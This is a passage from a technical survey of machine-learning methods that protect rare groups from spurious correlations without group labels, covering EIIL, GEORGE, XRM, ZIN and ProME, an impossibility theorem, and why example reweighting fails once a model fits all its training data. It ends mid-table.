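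On colored digits, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the designers' environments and 13.8% for ERM. On Waterbirds, with Group DRO as the final step, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. On a dataset of online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, while Group DRO with the true groups reached 69.8%. Creager and colleagues used a faster rule there, which in effect put the reference model's mistakes in one environment and its correct answers in the other. Just Train Twice divides the data the same way but then uses fixed weights.

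EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels in the colored digits. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than color, so ERM learned shape and did well. EIIL then split the data by whether the shape matched the label, which made shape look unreliable, and EIIL had poor test accuracy. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule based on color, EIIL did well at every noise level.

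### Clustering what the network has learned

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups in a network's features instead of its mistakes. Their method, GEORGE, also has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary class labels.
2. Within each class, take the features that enter the last layer, compress them to fewer dimensions and sort them into clusters. A measure of how well separated the clusters are determines their number, and an additional search looks for small clusters that the main one missed.
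3. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The method also chooses the stopping point by accuracy on the worst cluster in the validation data, so it never uses group labels.

Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect neglected groups to show up in a network's features. The network's answer depends only on its features, so if two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would have the same error rate on both. A difference in error rates therefore implies a difference in the distribution of features. If the error rates are 40% and 5%, the region of feature space that the network misclassifies contains 40% of one group and 5% of the other. However, the two groups need not form separate clusters, because a rare group may just be the edge of a larger cloud of points.

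The theorem by Sohoni and colleagues needs much stronger assumptions. Each group must have its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in some feature space, and the method must have access to that space. The method also gives each example a probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning it to just one. The gap between the trained model's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one then shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. This is the same rate as with true group labels. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to ensure such accurate estimates of the distributions in practice.

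| Worst-group result | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Handwritten digits with few 8s, accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Celebrity photographs, accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions without a colored patch, AUC | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy, AUC | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

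The clusters contained many examples from other groups. On Waterbirds, the cluster that best matched the waterbirds on land contained 91% of them, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. For blond men, the figures were 88% and 14%. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, blond men made up 93% of their cluster, and worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose to 87.3%, but results on the other datasets got worse. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of features, and an overseer without group labels cannot directly check which choice is better.

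The skin images are some of the best evidence that a method can find an unrecognized group. In 70% of runs, the benign lesions without a patch fell into distinct clusters. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The class and patch labels did not mark this distinction, although someone had to consult the medical records to interpret it. Knowing about the group did not help with training, since even Group DRO with the true labels did no better on it than ERM. These lesions may be hard to classify from a photograph.

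### One dataset, two explanations

Lin and colleagues proved that it is not possible in general to identify invariant features from inputs and labels alone. They use "invariant features" to mean the direct causes of the label, because the label depends on its causes in the same way when other things change.

Their example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y, each equal to 0 or 1. With colored digits in mind, call X₁ the shape and X₂ the color. The data come in equal parts from environments A and B, and there are two possible accounts of how they arose:

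- In the shape story, X₁ is a fair coin flip and the label copies it with probability 0.75. The color then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.9 in environment B. Shape is the invariant feature.
- In the color story, X₂ is a fair coin flip and the label copies it with probability 0.85. The shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.7 in environment B. Color is the invariant feature.

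The table shows how often each combination occurs.

| What matches the label | Shape story, A | Shape story, B | Color story, A | Color story, B | Pooled data, both stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 60.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Color only | 20.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

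The invariant feature is easy to find when the environments are marked. In the shape story, shape matches the label in 75% of cases in both environments (60 + 15 and 67.5 + 7.5), while color matches it in 80% of cases in one and 90% in the other. Once the data are pooled, the two stories give identical frequencies. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data therefore cannot tell which story is true, however much data it gets, and whichever feature it relies on, it fails if the other story is true.

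Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalizes the example. Let X_v be the invariant features and X_s the spurious ones behind a distribution P(X, Y) that pools several environments, with P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. Then there are other invariant and spurious features, X′_v and X′_s, such that

- X′_v differs from X_v and includes at least some of X_s, and
- X′_v and X′_s, together with some noise variables, generate the same distribution P(X, Y).

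The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. In the simplest case,

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | X_s, Y).

The right-hand side describes a procedure that draws the spurious feature first, then a label that depends on it, and finally the feature that used to be invariant. Each draw can be written as a fixed function of the earlier values and independent noise. The procedure is therefore a valid causal story in which the spurious feature causes the label, and it turns the shape story into the color story.

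Lin and colleagues then tested the example with images. They trained models on the standard colored digits, where shape is invariant, and on a new version built from the color story. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when color is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
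| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

The two datasets had the same frequencies in their training data but different causal structures. EIIL treated color as the shortcut in both, so its accuracy was about 50 points lower when color was invariant. ERM and Learning from Failure had the opposite problem and did worse when color was the shortcut. Learning from Failure scored 74.2% when color was invariant. Only IRM, which was given the environments, did well on both datasets.

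### What the theorem does not rule out

An overseer does not always need to find the causes of a label. In every Waterbirds image, the bird determines the label, so a model that relies on the bird is right about every group in the data, whether or not the bird causes the label. An overseer who only wants to protect those groups can therefore ignore causation. The theorem still matters if the relation between bird and label might change in a future environment.

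With colored digits, neither shape nor color always predicts the label. A model that follows shape is right in 75% of cases, whether or not the color matches the label. A model that follows color is right in 85% of cases overall, but in none of those where the color does not match. Shape is therefore the better choice if the cases with mismatched color are the group that matters, but by the same argument color is better if the cases with mismatched shape matter. Somebody has to decide which exceptions count as a neglected group, because the data alone do not determine it.

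People can often decide which features are irrelevant because they know what the label means. Anyone who understands the word "waterbird" knows that the background is irrelevant. This knowledge comes from outside the data, and it can help even with a shortcut nobody has noticed yet, if a method brings the shortcut to someone's attention. On the Waterbirds dataset, EIIL grouped most of the birds with mismatched backgrounds into one environment, and a person looking through it would probably see what they had in common. Creager and colleagues suggest using EIIL this way but leave it to future work.

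### Using the time or place of collection

Side information is anything recorded with an example besides its input and label, such as the date or the location. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses it to infer environments. A function ρ takes an example's side information Z and assigns the example, possibly in fractions, to one of K environments. The model minimizes

R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ],

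while ρ changes so as to maximize it. Here Φ selects the features, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ωₖ is a classifier trained for environment k alone. If the separate classifiers do better than the shared one, the features' relation to the label must differ between environments, and the difference in loss becomes a penalty.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features under two conditions. H(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy loss any model could achieve in predicting Y from X.

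- For every possible ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). In other words, side information adds nothing to what the invariant features reveal about the label.
- For every spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) larger than a positive constant, so the side information exposes the feature as unstable.

The theorem also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding further features does not cancel the penalty on a spurious one. Under somewhat different assumptions, the two conditions are also necessary. ZIN discards some of the invariant features if they fail their condition, and it keeps any spurious feature that looks stable under every split. Lin and colleagues' guarantees cover choosing among given features and linear combinations of features, but not features that a deep network learns.

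In the shape example, suppose environment A contains the images from before a certain date and environment B contains the later ones. Knowing the date then lowers the best achievable loss by 0.014 bits when predicting from color and does not lower it when predicting from shape, so both conditions hold. But the difference is small. Without the date, the best achievable loss is 0.610 bits from color alone and 0.811 bits from shape alone, so λ has to be above about 14 for shape alone to score better than color alone on the objective.

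A hospital could try the same with the chest drains. If the share of patients with a drain varies between wards, ZIN can use the ward to identify the drain as an unstable feature. But if one ward also has more patients whose collapsed lung is barely visible, knowing the ward helps with the diagnosis even after a careful look at the image. That violates the condition on the invariant features, so ZIN might discard real signs of disease. Lin and colleagues advise against side information that directly causes the label or results from it.

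Lin and colleagues' land-cover experiment illustrates the advice. The models learned to classify vegetation from satellite data outside Africa and were tested in Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% for ERM, 66.1% for ZIN with latitude and longitude, and 62.5% for ZIN with climate records. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain from climate records to climate itself being informative about vegetation.

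More side information can help. In celebrity photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, ERM had a worst test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one recorded attribute, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, none of which was gender. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. In a simulation where a spurious feature was much more reliable in the first half of a time period than in the second, ZIN had a worst accuracy of 85.4%, close to the 85.5% that IRM reached with the true split. ERM reached 57.3% and EIIL reached 16.8%.

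The conditions also explain why a method cannot use the labels as side information. If ρ can depend on the label, it can put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in another. The environment alone then determines the label, and even the invariant features look unstable. Lin and colleagues show that the same problem arises when a method can assign each example separately, as EIIL does.

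An overseer cannot verify either condition from the data, because doing so requires knowing which features are invariant. Even having real environments does not fully solve the problem. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyzes a model in which environments differ only in how a spurious signal shifts with the label. If the shift is the same in every environment, recovery is impossible. The paper's main criterion requires the differences between environments to cover every direction in which the spurious signal can point. Because E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, covering d directions takes at least d + 1 environments. Fewer can be enough if the signal has a simpler structure.

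### Betting on what a network learns first

Without side information, the theorem applies to any method that does not assume some causal explanations of the data never occur. The most common assumption, which Learning from Failure makes, is that networks learn the misleading feature faster than any other.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, rely on this assumption and need no group labels even for choosing settings. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data. For every example, the network that did not train on it makes a prediction. If this prediction disagrees with the label, XRM may replace the label with the prediction, with a probability of

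(p − 1/C) · C/(C − 1),

where p is the network's confidence and C the number of classes. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 gives a probability of 80%, and a confidence of 0.6 gives 20%. Each network therefore trains on the other's confident mistakes, and both come to rely more and more on the shortcut. Among the possible settings, Pezeshki and colleagues choose those that leave the most labels changed at the end of training. They then compare both networks' predictions with the original labels, and put every example that either network gets wrong into one environment and the rest into the other.

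Changing the labels keeps the networks from learning the exceptions. Just Train Twice does this by stopping training early. With XRM's environments, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on the celebrity photographs, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with human group labels. On colored digits, it reached 69.7% with XRM's environments but only 10.1% with the designers' environments, as expected, because color is the better predictor in both of the designers' environments. XRM also sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no recorded environments, separating planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes from less typical pictures.

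Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result, and they tested their method against it on four versions of the colored digits. In two versions, shape matches the label 75% of the time and color matches it 85% of the time. In the other two, these figures are reversed. The two versions in each pair have the same pooled data.

| Invariant feature | Shape matches label in training | Color matches label in training | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Using only the invariant feature |
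|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Color | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Color | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM did well whenever shape was invariant, even when shape was also the better predictor. So XRM's performance depends on which feature is faster to learn, whereas EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the misleading feature. When color was invariant, XRM did worse than ERM by 28 and 35 points. An overseer who applies XRM to a dataset without a harmful shortcut could therefore make the model considerably worse.

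The assumption is plausible for many image datasets, and results on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs support it. But researchers chose those datasets because ERM does badly on them, so the assumption is presumably more likely to hold there than on data that nobody has examined.

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. To get around this result, they add two assumptions. The relation between each spurious part of a graph and the label must vary across environments, and the same part, either invariant or spurious, must be the stronger predictor in every environment. They write that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample without side information.

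These two assumptions cannot do so by themselves. Both the shape story and the color story satisfy them, since in each the spurious feature varies and color is the stronger predictor in both environments, yet the two stories' pooled data are identical. The theorem of Chen and colleagues also requires an assistant model, typically trained with ERM, to split the data so that the spurious parts on the two sides have nothing in common beyond the label. Distinguishing the stories depends on this condition, which again depends on what a model happens to learn. Their method beat ERM by 7 to 30 points on artificial graphs, both when the invariant part was the stronger predictor and when the spurious part was. But no two of the four datasets were identical except for having the two strengths swapped, so the experiment did not test the counterexample itself.

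*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the network learns the shortcut first. After a short period of ordinary training, the method computes the average feature vector of each class. It scores every example by how much closer its features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, then splits the data at the median score. The lower half should contain the exceptions. Training continues with penalties for differences between the halves. Finally, the method refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on validation data with group labels, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

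Their Proposition 1 shows that all the exceptions land in the lower half if the network has learned a shortcut direction and noise in the features is small compared with the shortcut's effect. But splitting the data into halves can at most double the exceptions' share, from 5% to 10% on the Waterbirds training set.

Wang and colleagues also give a bound on the true worst-group loss. It is the sum of the average loss over the two halves, a term for the difference between them, and Bρ, where B is the highest possible loss and ρ measures how far the true groups are from the inferred halves. ρ is 0 if every group has the same distribution as one of the halves, and 1 if some group does not overlap with either. They do not estimate ρ in their experiments, but waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so they make up at most 2.4% of either half, and ρ is at least 0.976. Even if the model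 were perfect on both halves, the bound would guarantee an accuracy of at most 2.4% on waterbirds on land.

ProME nevertheless reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, and its ablations suggest that most of the gain came from refitting the last layer on validation data with group labels. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, including one without any penalty for differences between the halves. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the refit and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The group labels also settle the question that the theorem leaves open, because validation data balanced by background identify the background as the misleading feature.

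## Do example weights matter in a model that fits all its training data?

Group DRO, Just Train Twice and XRM look for neglected cases in different ways, but they all protect those cases by giving some training examples more weight than others. This can fail when a network is large enough to fit every training example. Once all the training losses are close to zero, any weighted average of them is too, so the network is nearly optimal for every choice of weights. It may still fail on new members of a rare group.

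Many models can fit the same training data, and the weights could still matter if they led training to a better one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that for certain kinds of model, training ends at the same model whatever the weights are.

### Why the weights drop out

Generalized reweighting, as Zhai and colleagues define it, covers any method that gives each example i a weight qᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ at training step t, with the weights summing to one, and adjusts the model to lower

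Σᵢ qᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM gives every example a weight of 1/n. Just Train Twice uses fixed, unequal weights in its second round, while Group DRO and CVaR DRO change the weights during training.

The proof is simplest for a linear model, f(x) = θ·x, with a squared loss and more parameters than examples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η Σᵢ qᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ (θ⁽ᵗ⁾·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

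Each step adds a sum of multiples of the inputs xᵢ to θ, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. The total movement from the starting point is therefore also such a sum, which means it lies in the span of the inputs. If the n inputs are linearly independent, the span has n dimensions, and fitting all n examples exactly imposes n independent equations. Exactly one movement in the span satisfies them. Any run whose training loss goes to zero therefore converges to the same θ, which depends on the examples and the starting point but not on the weights.

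Suppose a model scores photographs using three features: the bird's shape, the background and a speck of dust. It should score every waterbird 1 and every landbird −1.

| Training photo | Shape | Background | Speck | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Training that starts from zero ends at θ = (0.410, 0.295, 0.393), which gives both training photos a score of exactly 1. A new waterbird on land, without the speck, scores 0.410 − 2 × 0.295 = −0.18, so the model classifies it as a landbird. The parameters (1, 0, 0) would also fit both training photos and would classify the new bird correctly, but training cannot reach them because they lie outside the span. Counting the training photo of the waterbird on land 100 times would change the path of training but not its endpoint.

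Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every weight settles at a positive value. *Contextures* (2025), Zhai's doctoral thesis, restates the result and explains that the weights have to be positive because a weight of zero deletes the example, and the solution that training reaches depends on which examples are in the data. CVaR DRO gives most examples a weight of zero at any one time, so it does not meet this condition. If it still brings every loss to zero, it reaches the same solution as ERM.

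Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic or cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so the parameters grow without limit. Their direction determines the predicted classes. For linear models, this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason why weights do not affect this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 100 is the same as including 100 copies of it, which does not move the boundary.

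### Wide networks and six digits

Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide, fully connected networks. The inputs must have bounded size, the learning rate must be small, the last layer's weights must start at zero, and the example weights must settle at positive values. Under these conditions, a reweighted network and an ERM network give outputs on any new input that differ by at most an amount proportional to width^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes a network 16 times as wide.

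The extension works because each parameter of a very wide network changes so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results from this "lazy" regime may not carry over to ordinary networks, which change their features as they learn. Their classification result for networks also requires a penalty on the parameters, because the linear approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit.

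An experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, illustrates the theorem. A linear model with 784 parameters was trained on them three times, once with ERM, once with equal total weight for the two digits, and once with Group DRO. All three runs reached zero training loss and converged to the same parameters. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment included no test on new images, so it gives no evidence about how well the three methods perform on rare groups in practice.

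### Group DRO with and without strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019, before the general theorem. They compared ERM and Group DRO under standard settings, with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and with early stopping. They used Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and a set of sentence pairs. The task for each pair is to classify whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

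| Setting | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | Celebrity photographs | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | Celebrity photographs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | Celebrity photographs | 25.0% | 88.3% |
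| Early stopping | Sentence pairs | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, every model got at least 99% of its worst group's training examples right. Group DRO made almost no difference on two of the datasets, as the theorem suggests. Sagawa and colleagues describe the overall result as no improvement, but on Waterbirds Group DRO was 17 points better than ERM. Real networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, and perfect training accuracy does not mean zero loss, so the weights can still have some influence.

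The penalty and early stopping did not help rare groups by themselves. They made ERM worse on both image datasets, because when a network cannot fit all its training data, its errors fall first on the rare group. With the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images on Waterbirds, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. When a model cannot fit every group, the weights can affect which groups it fits.

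The penalty has to be large. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 10,000 times its default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on the celebrity photographs. Zhai and colleagues later proved that if a penalized wide network still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most a constant times √ε. In their six-digit experiment, all three methods reached the same endpoint with a penalty of 0.1. They reached different endpoints with a penalty of 10, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

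The bird example shows the same effect when we add a penalty of μ/2 times the squared length of θ to the sum of half the squared errors. With μ = 0.01, the new waterbird on land still scores −0.18, even if its training counterpart has ten times the weight. With μ = 5, it scores −0.006 without the extra weight and 0.09 with it, so the weight now changes the classification. But the larger penalty also lowers the score of the typical training photo from 1 to 0.36.

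An overseer who relies on a penalty has to tune its strength, and the right value depends on the model. On the sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues got similar or worse results with a stronger penalty. Even with a well-chosen penalty, a model generalizes worse to some groups than to others. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is another setting to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but it requires knowing the size of each group.

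### Why stopping early helps

The theorem does not apply to early stopping, because training ends before the different training paths converge. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, calculated these paths for a simplified network trained with a squared loss, where half of the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. The network first learns to tell the common classes apart, then to separate common from rare classes, and finally to tell the rare classes apart.

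With equal weights, the delay between learning the earliest and the latest of these distinctions is √R − 1 times as long as learning the earliest one takes. If each example's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its class's frequency, the delay is

√2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1,

which never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For R = 10, the delays are 2.16 and 0.13. Both versions end at the same solution, but the weighted one learns the rare classes much sooner.

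Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar pattern in a small network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without example weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With example weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. These digits are labeled classes, though, and a rare group inside a class may behave differently.

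*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a re-test on CIFAR-10 photographs, also found that weights affected predictions early in training and that the effect faded with more epochs.

The stopping time then needs tuning. In their most careful comparison, Sagawa and colleagues stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Training with fixed weights that gave every group an equal share reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on the celebrity photographs, somewhat below Group DRO. On the sentence pairs it reached 64.8%, less than ERM's 66.4%, because it put too much emphasis on one rare group at the expense of others. Zhai and colleagues also cite two large comparisons in which methods of this kind did not significantly improve on ERM in real applications, even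 with early stopping.

### Losses with a heavier tail

For classifiers, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss. An example's margin z is positive when the model classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the model's confidence. At large margins, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z). Since 100 · e^(−z) ≈ e^(−(z − 4.6)), an example with a weight of 100 has about the same weighted loss as an ordinary example whose margin is 4.6 lower. As training continues and all the margins grow, a difference of 4.6 becomes negligible by comparison.

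Their replacement has a polynomial tail. For margins of at least β, the loss is

ℓ(z) = 1 / [z − (β − 1)]^α,

and below β it can be any suitable decreasing function that joins on smoothly. With α = 1, an example with a weight of 100 needs a margin about 100 times as large to have the same weighted loss, and that ratio does not fade as margins grow. For linear models and data that a straight boundary can separate, Wang and colleagues prove that the direction of θ converges to the one that minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ/zᵢ^α, where wᵢ is the weight of example i. The weights therefore affect the endpoint.

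They also studied a simplified problem with two clusters of data, one with τ times as many training examples as the other. With α = 1, weights of about τ³ on the rare class can bring the test error close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart. For an imbalance of 10 to 1, that means a weight of 1,000 instead of the usual 10. When the imbalance is severe, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

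The experiments used photographs of cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1, and a 2% sample of the celebrity photographs whose smallest group had 33 images. All the networks kept training after they reached 100% training accuracy. With weights, the polynomial loss gave a test accuracy up to 9 points higher than cross-entropy. Raising the usual weights to a power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the celebrities improved the polynomial loss's accuracy further. The theory recommends cubing the weights, but Wang and colleagues used the largest powers at which training stayed stable.

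Zhai repeated the six-digit experiment with both losses. With the logistic loss, training stopped because the computer had rounded the remaining loss to zero. At that point, the directions of the reweighted and ERM models differed by about 0.06. With the polynomial loss, the difference was above 0.22 and still growing.

An overseer who uses this loss has to tune α and the power of the weights, and know which examples deserve more weight. Wang and colleagues computed their weights from labeled classes and groups. In principle, the weights could come from a first model's mistakes, but some of those mistakes may be wrongly labeled examples, and the loss would preserve the influence of their weights too.

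They found that discarding examples from the larger classes or groups until all were equal in size worked well compared with other methods. The theorem does not apply to deletion because deletion changes the data that determine the endpoint, but this method also requires knowing the groups.

### Held-out examples and the last layer

Computing example weights on held-out data prevents memorization from hiding failures, but the theorem still applies if a large network then fits the weighted examples perfectly. Group DRO with XRM's groups, for example, may still need early stopping or a strong penalty.

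Automatic Feature Reweighting and MARLA train on the held-out examples themselves and adjust only the last layer. MARLA's correction can have as few as 10 parameters, normally far too few to fit hundreds of examples exactly. A full last layer with 4,096 weights could fit all 959 images in a fifth of the Waterbirds training set, so Automatic Feature Reweighting also relies on its penalty and on when training stops.

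Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best class weight for a last layer that cannot fit all its data. They assume two bell-shaped clusters of features and a squared loss. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and the common class, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

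π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ).

If the rare class is 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the formula gives a weight of 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7, compared with the usual 4. The formula works only if δ is below 2π₊, which means the rare class needs more than half as many examples as there are features. Above that limit on δ, no weight equalizes the errors.

Taken literally, this means a layer with 2,048 features would need more than 1,024 examples of the rare class. In practice, most features carry little information. When Stromberg and colleagues trained a network to recognize straight hair in the celebrity photographs, three directions accounted for 99% of the variance in its features. They got useful weights by using 3 as the number of features, though they describe this choice as heuristic. Their tests covered labeled classes, so an overseer would still have to guess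 π₊ for an unrecognized group.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that weights do matter at this stage. Retraining the last layer did not improve on ERM when the held-out data had the same mix of groups as the training data, but it helped considerably when the mix was more even. They conclude that Automatic Feature Reweighting works mainly because its weights make the groups more equal. They also found that the last layer approaches the max-margin classifier extremely slowly, so the endpoint in the theorem may be far from where training stops.

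### Does present-day training reach the endpoint?

Developers now often fine-tune a large pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Zhai says that deep learning models usually have more parameters than training examples. This makes a perfect fit possible, but a short period of fine-tuning may not achieve one.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how closely a language model fits such data. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on long worked answers to questions about mathematics, coding and other subjects. Every run had 51,200 updates, but the runs differed in how many distinct examples they used and how often they repeated them. The table shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of one) matched the training text,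 and its average accuracy on three hard reasoning tests.

| Passes through the data | Examples | Training tokens predicted correctly | Accuracy on reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |

After a single pass, the theorem's premise does not hold because the model still has substantial training loss, so weights can affect what it learns. The model also trains on each example only once, so its loss on the example at that point is in effect a held-out loss, and memorization of that example cannot hide a failure.

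After 32 passes, the model has memorized its training data, much like the ERM network on Waterbirds. The higher test scores give developers a reason to train this way. Kopiczko and colleagues did not test example weights or measure rare groups, so we don't yet know how much influence weights would still have in such a model.

Pretraining also matters because the final model depends on where training starts. In the bird example, a model that starts at (1, 0, 0), relying only on shape, already fits both photos and stays there, so it also gets the new waterbird on land right. A model that starts at (0, 0.5, 0), relying only on the background, learns to fit both photos but gives the new bird a score of −0.48, worse than the −0.18 from a model that starts at zero. Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining and additional data are more promising than new weighting schemes. Neither requires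 a list of groups, but an overseer cannot tell from a perfect fit to the training data which of these starting points a model resembles.

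## How do the methods perform when no one supplies group labels?

Researchers have used group labels to tune settings in most group-agnostic methods. Without the labels, some methods lose most of their advantage over ERM, while others lose very little.

### Labels that return through model selection

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, a method that needs group labels throughout. SCER adds a penalty to Group DRO that discourages the classifier from using features that differ between, say, land and water backgrounds within one class. The paper compares SCER with 19 other methods and lists where each one uses group labels. It lists Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure as needing them only for validation, and ERM as never needing them.

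They then explain that they chose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, so that all the methods had the same information. This is a fair way to rank methods, but it means that every score, including ERM's, comes from a model selected using group labels.

Using group labels to choose the model affects the score even for ERM, which ignores groups during training. On the celebrity photographs, Park and colleagues quote an ERM score of 62.6%, from runs in which researchers chose the model using group labels. In the same benchmark, ERM scores 57.6% when the model is chosen without them. The five-point difference comes from choosing different settings and a different stopping point.

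One of their experiments withheld the group labels. They used EIIL to infer environments in the colored digits, then trained on those environments with SCER and with Group DRO. SCER reached an average accuracy of 72.6% and Group DRO 68.2%, but results varied between runs by more than that difference. The inferred environments matched the true split in over 95% of cases, so this was also an easy test of training without group labels.

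### Just Train Twice with and without labels

Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with 24 other methods on seven datasets under three conditions:

- With no knowledge of groups, they chose settings and stopping times by accuracy on the worst class, such as "waterbird" or "landbird".
- With partial knowledge, they chose by accuracy on the worst of the known groups and then tested on all groups.
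- With complete knowledge, they chose by accuracy on the worst of all the groups in the test.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for four methods that do not use group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds, no knowledge | Waterbirds, complete | Celebrity photographs, no knowledge | Celebrity photographs, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
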